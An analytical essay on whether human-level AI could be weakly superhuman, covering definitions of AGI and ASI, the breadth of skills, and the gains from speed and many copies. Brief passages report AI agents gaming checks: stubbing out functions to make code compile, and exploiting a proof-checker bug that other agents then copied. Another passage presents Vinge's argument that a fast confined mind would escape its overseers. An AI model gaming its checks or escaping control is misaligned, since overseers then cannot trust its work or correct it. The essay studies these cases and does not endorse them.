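# Whether a human-level AI could be weakly superhuman, and where a practical ceiling on capability would lie

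## What "human-level" and "weakly superhuman" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call a system human-level when it performs a task, or a wide range of tasks, about as well as people do, and superhuman when it performs them better. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at human level across most kinds of mental work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means one far above that level. A system between the two would match people or slightly outperform them, and it is an open question whether progress in AI will slow down or end in that range.

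A system that does everything as well as people do, and nothing better, can still exceed them in some respects, because "as well as people" doesn't specify how long the work takes or which people are meant. For example, a system that writes a legal brief of average quality in four seconds matches the average lawyer on quality but is faster than every lawyer. One could object that writing a brief in four seconds is a different task from writing one in a week, so the system was never merely equal at everything. This preserves the inference that a system merely equal to people at everything exceeds them at nothing, but only by including in "everything" many tasks that nobody has in mind when they speak of human-level AI.

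### Weak and strong superhumanity

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "weak superhumanity" to mean a human-equivalent mind that thinks much faster than people do. He introduced the term while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge thought the prisoner would surely find a way to escape within some years of their own time. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he argued that a dog's mind would not arrive at human insight however fast it ran.

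Five years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made the same distinction in *Re*, an e-mail reply about what superintelligence could achieve. He described weak superintelligence as a human-like brain running at an accelerated clock speed, perhaps a person uploaded to a computer, and strong superintelligence as both faster and qualitatively superior.

On this usage, a human-level AI can be weakly superhuman, because it can match people in the quality of every piece of work and still do more of it in the same time. The same reasoning covers running many copies at once and combining in one mind skills that people hold separately, since neither changes the quality of the mind. Vinge's definition mentions neither, but "weakly superhuman" can easily be extended to both.

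Later writers have used the words more loosely. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's subsequent book, describes a curve on which machine intelligence passes human level, then the level of all human civilisation, and then reaches "strong superintelligence". "Strong" here refers to a level of capability, rather than a difference in kind as it did in 1998. Researchers who work on keeping AI systems under control also talk of "slightly superhuman" models, meaning systems a little better than the best person at a task. Some people call these "weakly superhuman" too. Towards AI's *Outsmarting the Masters*, a blog summary of work on having weaker models supervise stronger ones, mentions the idea of aligning a slightly superhuman model first and then using it to align the next.

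Being slightly better than humans is different from being weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, which means having a human-level mind that runs faster. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion at the same time control is slightly superhuman, but not in Vinge's sense. An average accountant's mind run a thousand times faster is weakly superhuman in his sense, though each set of accounts it produced would be of average quality.

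### Human-level compared with whom?

The other gap, about which people are meant, is more troublesome. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* says that people differ so much at any given kind of cognitive work that there is no "human level", and that because intelligence has many dimensions, an AI system will be far beyond people on some and well below them on others. The phrase has a meaning only when somebody names the reference group with whom the system is to compete. That group could be unskilled adults, median adults, median experts, the best individuals, or an organised group such as a company or a research field.

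Writers have picked nearly all of these, often using the same word for different ones. One Useful Thing, a newsletter, calls performance superhuman if it is better than that of most humans. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, one of which requires a system to be better than the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills. So a system that outperforms 60 per cent of people at everything is superhuman by the first definition but not even AGI by the second.

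Definitions at the upper end also differ on whether groups count. An old *FAQ* on superintelligence defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* explicitly excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. However, OpenAI's scale of AI progress includes a level for a system that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) noted that Google DeepMind's scale has no such level.

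This vagueness has practical effects. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester complained that several of the requirements Marcus then argued from look more like superintelligence than AGI. Huang and Marcus had no shared reference group, so their disagreement could hardly have been about a fact.

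DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is the most widely used attempt to define the groups. It grades systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and on generality, the range of tasks on which they do that well. A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may reach a higher one on some. The paper rated the leading language models as of September 2023 "Emerging", the lowest level that counts as AI at all, because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but did most other things less well. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they guess that it will be very high and probably not 100 per cent.

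The scheme's percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction makes little difference for common skills, but it raises the standard greatly for translating Finnish or writing software, because the median adult cannot do these things at all and the median skilled adult can do them for a living.

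*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's fullest recent treatment of what lies above AGI, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues (2023), which is the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and does not dwell on the difference. It defines ASI as a system that beats large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything. This is a much higher bar than the top level of the 2023 scheme, which requires only beating every individual. A machine that outdid each living scientist but lost to a good laboratory of a thousand people would be ASI under the 2023 definition but not the 2026 one.

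A third scale, used by writers on AI alignment, grades a system within one domain by how it does in contests with people and by whether people still have anything to add, rather than by percentiles.

| Scheme | Level | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Emerging | Equal or somewhat exceed an unskilled human |
| | Competent | Reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
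| | Expert | Reach at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| | Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | Reach at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| | Superhuman (ASI, if general) | Outperform 100 per cent of humans |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | Match roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks |
| | ASI | Exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks |
| Relative ability, one domain at a time | Par-human | Win sometimes and lose sometimes against people |
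| | High-human | Perform as well as exceptionally competent people |
| | Superhuman | Always win |
| | Efficient | Play so well that human advice adds nothing |
| | Optimal | Perform perfectly, so that no improvement is possible |

Computer chess has climbed most of the third ladder. A home computer in 1991 was about as good as a strong amateur. The best machines were high-human just before 1996 and superhuman by 2006, but a human partner could still help them until around 2016. That last decade shows that a system can beat everyone and still make mistakes that people can spot. The rungs don't always come in this order. People can easily learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an optimal program is not superhuman. The game has no headroom, meaning no gap between the best human result and the best attainable one.

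These definitions are not quite settled enough to measure with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the levels of Morris and colleagues still need a fuller account of how percentiles map onto them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". They propose five grades of breadth instead. The objection matters here because the older scheme puts a system at human level on most tasks in the same category as one at human level on all of them, though the two could differ a good deal in what they can accomplish.

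Definitions also differ in which people they compare AI with and what tools those people may use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people may use tools, including AI tools. Genewein and colleagues point out that if any tool were allowed, people could match ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. They therefore define AGI relative to today's individuals and, for ASI, restrict the technology that the human experts may use.

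### A scale with no human mark on it

Percentiles have a further drawback, which psychologists' tests share. An IQ score states how someone performed relative to a larger group, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, thought this unsuitable for machines, some of which might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. They wanted an absolute measure. Theirs, now called the Legg-Hutter score, is the average reward that an agent earns over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more:

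$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

π is the agent, which may be a program or a person at a keyboard. Each μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head, but if the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.

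The remaining term is the weight, which halves with every extra bit of K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe therefore has about a thousandth the weight of one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that applies the principle well will, on average, score well. Specialists do badly. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess machine, scores close to zero because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that tabulates which actions have led to reward ranks above it.

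The score makes intelligence a continuum. It is a real number that does not depend on how any other agent performs, and nothing in the formula represents humans. The only special point is the maximum, which belongs to an idealised agent called AIXI. Humans must fall somewhere below that, but Legg and Hutter did not know where, and they wondered whether humans would score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Genewein and colleagues conclude from this that they need no exact thresholds for AGI and ASI, as long as the two are a significant distance apart. They add that a smooth scale is compatible with jagged systems, which are strong at some tasks and weak at others.

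The formula is of very little use as a test because K is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that it is not straightforward to build a practical test from a score that is only asymptotically computable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which is the basis for the formula's weights.

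That second objection weakens the score more than the idea of a continuum. With any other weights, the average is still a real number with nothing to mark the human level. But changing the weights can move the top of the scale. If all the weight is on tic-tac-toe, a bright child already has the maximum score. Genewein and colleagues allow that one might count only tasks of current and future human interest, and if most of those turned out to resemble tic-tac-toe, people would be close to the ceiling. The formula rules out a boundary at human level that is inherent to intelligence, but not one that comes from the tasks people care about or the resources needed to improve further.

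### Two questions

The question of whether AI will surpass people tends to cover two different disputes. One is a conceptual dispute about whether being at human level at everything already counts as superhuman. One can answer this without further progress in AI, by choosing a reference group, deciding whether speed and numbers count, and reasoning from there. Genewein and colleagues think that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, but above it at none, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

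The other question, which calls for a forecast, is whether capability will plateau near human level. A plateau is a lasting halt or near-halt in capability growth while inputs such as computing power keep rising. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems. That qualification shows how easily the two questions can be confused, because a collective of human-level systems may surpass people without any member having improved.

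The answers are independent. Someone may believe both that AI progress will stop at the level of a good professional and that millions of fast, tireless systems at that level would together outperform any human institution. So the argument that superhuman AI will never arrive because AI will level off at human ability also has to assume that human-level systems would not become superhuman by running faster or being copied many times.

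The forecast depends on what kind of limit would halt progress. A theoretical limit is set by physics, logic or mathematics, and no system can pass it. A practical limit is the level at which further gains require more resources than anyone can supply, or no longer change the result.

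## Whether matching people at every task already exceeds any person

An AI system that matched human experts at every task would have a combination of abilities that no person has. A good cardiologist may know a little tax law and no Finnish, and a working life is too short to train for more than a few professions. This breadth seems enough to call the system superhuman, even if it existed in one copy, worked at human speed and never did a task better than a human expert would.

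Genewein and colleagues place a system that matches people at every task between their AGI and their ASI, though they don't argue for the classification, because they have no use for finer levels. One such generalist working at human speed would fall far short of their ASI, which must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. *Keep the Future Human* sets a lower bar, applying the label "super-human" to a system that can do roughly all human intellectual work at or beyond expert level on its own, provided that it also learns efficiently.

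Both classifications specify experts. If the system were only average at everything, the breadth argument would be much weaker.

### How rare all-round ability is

Suppose there are 20 independent skills, so that knowing how good someone is at one gives no information about the others. The chance that a person is above the median in all 20 is one half to the 20th power, or about 1 in a million. By that reckoning, a system that was average at everything would match a very unusual person.

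But skills aren't independent. People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, and Lubinski (2009) describes human abilities as organised around a general factor, with separate mathematical, spatial and verbal factors beneath it. Suppose instead that each pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5 and that the scores are jointly normal, meaning that they follow the bell curve both singly and in combination. A formula in *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025), a geometry paper, gives the chance of being above the median in all 20:

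$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{20}\,\varphi(x)\,dx = \int_0^1 u^{20}\,du = \frac{1}{21}$$

Here x is a person's general ability, φ(x) is the bell curve, and Φ(x), or u, is the share of people with general ability below x. At a correlation of exactly 0.5, general ability and skill-specific factors matter equally to each skill. Someone at the 70th percentile of general ability then has a 70 per cent chance of being above the median in any one skill, but less than a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.7 to the power of 20) of being above it in all 20. The chance of being above the median in all 20 is 36 per cent for someone at the 95th percentile, and averages 1 in 21 over the whole population.

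So a large school class would probably contain such a person, and nobody would call that pupil superhuman. Adding more skills lowers the chance only slowly, to 1 in n + 1 for n skills, and even more slowly at higher correlations. The bounds in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) imply that at a correlation of two thirds, quadrupling the number of skills roughly halves the chance.

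A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and it would be too high for some traits. In *The number of exceptional people* (2025), the psychologist Gilles Gignac looked at intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability, whose correlations with one another run from −0.03 to 0.42. Gignac put the share of people who are above average on all three at 16.27 per cent. It would be 12.5 per cent if the traits were independent. Two of the three are personality traits, so these figures are only a rough guide to skills.

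Raising the standard from the median to the top 1 per cent changes the picture. The same formula, with a higher threshold, gives these chances:

| Standard reached in every skill | 20 independent skills | 20 skills correlated at 0.5 | 100 skills correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | About 1 in 1 million | 1 in 21 | 1 in 101 |
| In the top 1 per cent | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | About 1 in 730,000 | About 1 in 40 million |

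These people are rare, but in a world of about eight billion the model still predicts some 11,000 of them for 20 skills and 200 for 100 skills. Taken literally, the model contradicts the premise that nobody is an expert at everything. The premise survives because the model treats skills as something people simply have, whereas professional skills take years of training. Talents for different professions may go together, but the years someone spends training in surgery leave less time for learning law.

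Even very able people are often better at one kind of reasoning than another. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed young adults who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, and divided them into high-verbal, high-mathematical and more even groups. Choosing people for one extreme score tends to produce uneven profiles anyway, which weakens this evidence.

The choice of reference group therefore matters a great deal. Morris and colleagues use the median of skilled adults. A system at that level in every profession is an expert in all of them by ordinary standards, so the breadth argument applies to it in full. If the median is instead that of the whole population, the same label describes a system that mostly can't do surgery or speak Finnish.

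### The weakest skill arrives last

A system that equalled people at everything and beat them at nothing may never exist. Machines acquire some skills faster than others, and a system counts as human-level at every task only when its worst skill has caught up. By then, its other skills will have passed human level. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, concluded that the first "human-level" machine in this sense would be much better than people at many skills, and might not look human-level at all.

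Suppose a system has 100 independent skills that all rise together as it improves, and their levels vary around their average with a standard deviation equal to the one found among people. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 100 random draws from a bell curve are 5.015 standard deviations apart on average. The mean is halfway between them, so when the weakest skill reaches the human median, the average skill is already about 2.5 standard deviations above it.

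A person 2.5 standard deviations above the median is better than about 99.4 per cent of people. More than half of the system's skills would be in the human top 1 per cent, and its best skill would be at a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. The result does not depend much on how finely one divides up the skills, since the gap is still about 1.5 standard deviations with only 10 skills.

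The gap is more sensitive to the other assumptions. If half the variation in the system's skill levels were common to all its skills, they would lie closer together and the gap would shrink to about 1.8 standard deviations. Developers also work on weak spots. If they raised the ten weakest skills to the median this way, the average skill would then be only about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, roughly the 90th percentile. Defining AGI as matching people at most tasks rather than all also shrinks the gap, because the system then qualifies while its worst skills are still below the median. If "most" meant just over half, the average skill would be no higher than the median.

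On the other hand, a machine's abilities probably vary across tasks by more than one human standard deviation. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on AI that modestly exceeds people, notes that computers beat us at multiplying large numbers by an astronomical factor, and at chess by a much smaller one. A few standard deviations of human ability would be tiny on that scale. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models already are.

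The calculation assumes that the strong skills keep improving while the weak ones catch up. If something stopped every skill near human level, the profile would flatten, and a system could exist that only matched people at everything. The uneven-profile argument is a reason to expect AI to pass human level in most skills before it reaches that level in all of them, but it can't show that there is no ceiling.

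### Whether a broad system can be ranked above people

Saying that a broad system exceeds every person seems to require a way of comparing minds overall. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that there is a non-arbitrary way to do this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and the number of possible goals and environments is vast. Ranking two minds on a single scale requires sorting tasks into types, deciding how much each type counts and combining the scores. One way of doing this might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, might give it a very different score.

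The breadth argument can avoid much of this objection. If a system is at least as good as a given person at every task and better at some, it ranks higher under any weighting that counts the tasks it does better, so the comparison doesn't require deciding how much skill in cardiology is worth relative to skill in Finnish.

However, an expert at everything does not exceed everyone in that sense. A system at the 99th percentile in each field is a worse cardiologist than the best cardiologist alive. To say that it exceeds her, we have to judge that its thousands of other abilities outweigh a small deficit in cardiology. I think almost anyone would accept this, but it depends on how we weight the abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no fact about intelligence settles it. Only a system that matched the best person in every field would avoid the need for such a judgement.

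They also doubt that AI will match people at everything. They contrast "familiar intelligence", which works like ours, with "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share. They argue that people will probably keep an advantage somewhere as long as machines have a different architecture from ours, so a system with striking strengths and some lasting gaps is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. Their examples include reading everyday visual scenes and feats of manual dexterity, which ordinary people manage effortlessly and machines do not.

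This is more convincing as an explanation of why machines and people find different things hard than as a forecast. A difference in architecture explains why an image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but developers might still be able to fix the fault. If some gaps did last, a system could be far better than people in nearly every field without ever being human-level at every task. AI Impacts similarly warns that the effects people predict for human-level AI may arrive before any system technically qualifies.

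### Whether human ability is general at all

The breadth argument also assumes that people can do a wide range of things. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reject this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution fitted people to a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, and it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does.

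Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that brains are general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with him. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

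Both sides could be right, since one means what a brain could learn without limits and the other means what it learns within them. The breadth argument holds in both cases. If all human skills are a small fraction of what is possible, a system expert in all of them still has more expertise than any person, who is expert in only a few, though this is less impressive than the word "everything" suggests.

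Their argument for specialisation is a stronger objection. A system that spreads finite resources over many tasks should do worse at each one than a system that concentrates on it. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem, and "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a model worse at another. They conclude that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either.

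If so, an expert at everything might be a poor thing to build, but that argument compares it with specialised machines, not with people. A general system could be worse than AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialised program, at predicting the structure of proteins and still be better at it than every biologist. The theorem is also less restrictive than it sounds, because the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and that a single general model can send each query to a specialised part of itself.

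Their own proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This suggests a weaker version of the breadth argument, in which the system doesn't have to be an expert at everything at once. A system that could master any profession in a week would also exceed every individual, even though it might know only three professions at a given time.

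### What one mind gains over a team of specialists

Organisations exist largely to bring together skills that no member has alone. A hospital, for example, has a cardiologist, a tax lawyer and perhaps someone who speaks Finnish. A system could therefore exceed every individual in breadth and still offer only what an employer can get by hiring several people. The question is then whether having all the skills in one system makes a difference.

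Combining different kinds of expertise in a single mind would help when a problem falls between fields and nobody knows there is a question to ask. For example, a materials scientist at a firm designing a hip implant might choose an alloy that wears slowly. An immunologist would know that the particles it sheds inflame the surrounding tissue, and a lawyer would know that changing the alloy late means repeating a clinical trial. Even if the firm employs all three, the materials scientist has no reason to consult the others, because the alloy is excellent by her own standards. A single mind with all three kinds of knowledge could reject the alloy at the start.

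The opportunities to miss such a connection multiply quickly as fields are added. Twenty fields form 190 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. A team with one specialist in each field depends on the right two people talking. A single mind that knows both facts may also fail to connect them, as people often do, so breadth makes such discoveries possible without guaranteeing them. Genewein and colleagues follow the philosopher Margaret Boden in distinguishing between combining familiar ideas and creating entirely new ways of thinking. Breadth most obviously helps with combining familiar ideas.

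A generalist also saves time. Second Thoughts points out that differences in skill compound across the stages of a project: a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long overall. With five such stages the factor would be 32. A specialist working alone faces these delays whenever the project leaves her field, but a generalist doesn't. A team avoids most of the delay by giving each stage to an expert, but it has to spend time on explanations and meetings, and it can stall while waiting for the one person who understands some part of the project.

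How much an AI would gain from matching people at every task is an empirical question, and comparing it with human polymaths is not much help. Genewein and colleagues say that a modern research institution can solve problems across disciplines that no single polymath could. But human polymaths are expert in only a handful of fields, so their failure at these problems doesn't tell us how a mind expert in every field would do.

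The same report attributes the intelligence of human organisations mainly to two things, the diversity that comes from specialisation and the ability to work in parallel. An expert at everything has that diversity by itself, with less friction, but cannot work in parallel. If a project takes 20 specialists a year, and they spend a tenth of that time coordinating with one another, a generalist who needs no coordination and works at human speed will still take 18 years.

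## What speed and copies add to a human-level mind

A generalist that needs 18 years to do the work of 20 specialists would need a little over nine weeks if it thought a hundred times faster and the project required only thinking. Most projects also involve waiting for things like test results, building permits or replies from suppliers, and faster thought doesn't shorten those waits.

Amdahl's law gives the size of this effect. It goes back to an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about machines with several processors. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let thinking run s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

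$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If a project takes 100 days and 90 of them are spent thinking, thinking a hundred times faster cuts those 90 days to 0.9. The other ten days don't change, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times faster. Thinking a million times faster, as in Vinge's story of the prisoner, would save less than one more day, and no speed-up in thinking could make the project run more than 10 times faster. Genewein and colleagues expect their ASI to finish a task in at most a tenth of the time human experts need. A system that relied on speed alone could do so only on tasks where thinking takes up at least 90 per cent of the experts' time.

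The ceiling of 10 holds only if the faster mind goes about the project in the same way. It has a reason to work differently, because thinking now takes it much less time than waiting. If thinking twice as much let it plan better and halve the waiting, the project would need 180 days' worth of thought, which takes 1.8 days, and five days of waiting. The total would be 6.8 days, nearly 15 times faster than the original 100. For a person, the same trade would lengthen the project from 100 days to 185. How much waiting can be replaced by thinking depends on the field, since some experiments have no substitute.

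A sped-up mind may also be unable to use all its extra time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that introduced weak superhumanity, Vinge guessed that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. If it ran a million times faster than a human mind, three weeks would be more than 50,000 years of its own time. Current AI models stop benefiting much sooner. According to Genewein and colleagues, a model's performance on a question plateaus fairly quickly as it is given more computing power to think. For now, extra speed is more useful for working through many problems than for thinking more deeply about one.

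### A year's programming in eleven days

A software project from May 2026 shows the combined effect of speed and numbers. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it. He did it in 11 days by directing AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as compilers. If his estimate is right, the rewrite was about 33 times faster in calendar time.

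He set up about 50 workflows. In a typical one, a copy of Anthropic's model Claude wrote or repaired code, two other copies looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. As many as 64 copies worked at once, and at the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two days and clearing compiler errors took about 12 hours. Much of the remaining time went on getting the program to run and pass its tests, where the machine was often the bottleneck. A single slow search could freeze its disk for minutes, and it ran out of disk space and crashed several times. About two minutes into the first full run, the copies also began issuing version-control commands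 that disturbed one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to ban the commands. The product seems sound enough to use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

The task suited the method unusually well. It was a mechanical translation that kept the old design, and an existing test suite with a million assertions could show whether the new program behaved like the old one. Sumner, who knew the code intimately, monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong. For instance, some agents told to "get it to compile" replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the one-year figure used for comparison is his own guess. Nobody ran the port with a single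 copy, so the case can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of using many copies.

### What copying adds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over brains, all of which grow with computing power: faster thinking, faster input and output, a larger working memory, the ability to move to a different computer, exact copying, and the sharing of experience between copies. Copying carries over what a system has learned as well as its program, so a developer could train one specialist and start a thousand copies the same afternoon. But brains may use energy more efficiently, and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions partly because they can communicate so little at a time, a pressure that machines may lack.

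A hundred copies are less useful than one mind that runs a hundred times faster. The fast mind can do all the copies' work one task after another, but the copies can't divide up a chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Amdahl's formula applies here if f is the share of the work that can run in parallel. If half of a project has to be done in sequence, 100 copies finish it slightly less than twice as fast as one copy would.

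Instead of dividing the work, copies can all attempt the same problem. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A system with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent tries.

Somebody must still find the right answer among about 95 wrong ones. If a checker passes every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is p/(p + 0.01(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a single try is right. That share is 84 per cent when p is 5 per cent, but when p is below about 1 per cent, most accepted answers are wrong. More tries don't raise the share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

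| Chance that one try succeeds | Tries needed for a 99 per cent chance of a right answer | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 90 | 84 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 459 | 50 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | About 4,600 | 9 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | About 46,000 | 1 per cent |

A second checker with the same error rate would raise the share of right answers in the third row from 9 to 91 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. The Bun port used two reviewers in this way, but they were copies of one model and probably missed some of the same faults. The compiler and the tests were a more independent check.

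Many copies can also make a checker less reliable, since they search for its weaknesses as well as right answers. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon adopted the trick.

### Voting among copies

Where nobody can check the answers, the copies can vote, but voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters already have to be right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 independent voters will be right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time.

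Copies of one model have learned the same things and tend to go wrong on the same questions, so they are not independent voters, even though their answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time on the easier half of a test and 30 per cent of the time on the harder half averages 60 per cent. A vote among 101 copies will get nearly all of the easier half right and nearly all of the harder half wrong, so the score falls to about 50 per cent, and a million copies would do no better.

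Voting can succeed with fewer correct copies when a question has many possible answers. If the wrong answers are spread widely, the right one can win with 10 per cent of the vote. But copies that share a mistake will vote for the same wrong answer.

### The fast dog

Vinge argued that a dog's mind would not reach human insight however fast it ran. His argument applies to the case where p is zero. If a dog has no chance of proving a theorem, the formula for repeated tries gives zero for every n, so a billion dogs would do no better than one. The same holds for human-level minds and any insight wholly beyond them.

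It is hard to say which insights those would be, because a very small chance of success is hard to tell from none. If a problem has ten steps and a system gets each one right 5 per cent of the time, its chance of getting through all ten in one attempt is about 1 in 10 trillion, which is too low for repeated attempts to help in practice. But if a good checker confirms each step before the next begins, a step takes 20 tries on average and the whole problem about 200.

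Nobody in the Stone Age could have arrived at quantum mechanics alone, but people with much the same brains eventually did by building on results that others had tested and written down. Dogs presumably lack some ability this requires, such as a language in which to record results. We don't know whether human-level minds also lack an ability that further progress would require.

Vinge thought a group could exceed the level of its members. *The Coming Technological Singularity* counts large computer networks, together with their users, among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. It also suggests a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of parts, some of them very competent.

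Genewein and colleagues develop this possibility and in effect answer the dog argument. They suppose that individual AI systems plateau near human level, perhaps because they can't form new concepts, while effective computing power keeps growing through better algorithms and more and better hardware. Within a few years it might then be possible to run millions of copies. These could divide up problems and organise as companies or markets, and the result could be a superhuman organisation even if no member is a genius. They write that if the copies also ran orders of magnitude faster than people, it would be hard to deny that the whole was ASI.

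Human organisations also achieve more than their individual members, and a group of AI systems would have to outperform large organisations to count as ASI. Besides size and speed, the AI group's main advantage would be communication. A human chief executive learns what thousands of employees know through layers of managers, each of whom leaves things out. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to everyone. Genewein and colleagues leave open which problems such groups could solve and whether identical models can achieve more together than separately.

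### What human groups show

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

Most of the voters would have lost quickly to Kasparov on their own, so the group was far stronger than its typical member. Voting alone can't explain this, because players also discussed the position on a forum, ran chess programs and heard recommendations from several strong young players, including Irina Krush, who led much of the analysis. The World's strength came largely from finding its best ideas and getting people to vote for them. Yet tens of thousands of people with good advice still lost to one exceptional player. The game was not a clean experiment, since Kasparov read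 the World's forum and there were complaints about irregular voting near the end, but it gives little support to the idea that numbers can substitute for quality.

Research fields are better evidence of what large numbers of minds can add. No individual could design and manufacture a modern computer chip, but the industry does so routinely. Adding researchers still brings diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that keeping chips improving at the same exponential rate, known as Moore's law, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

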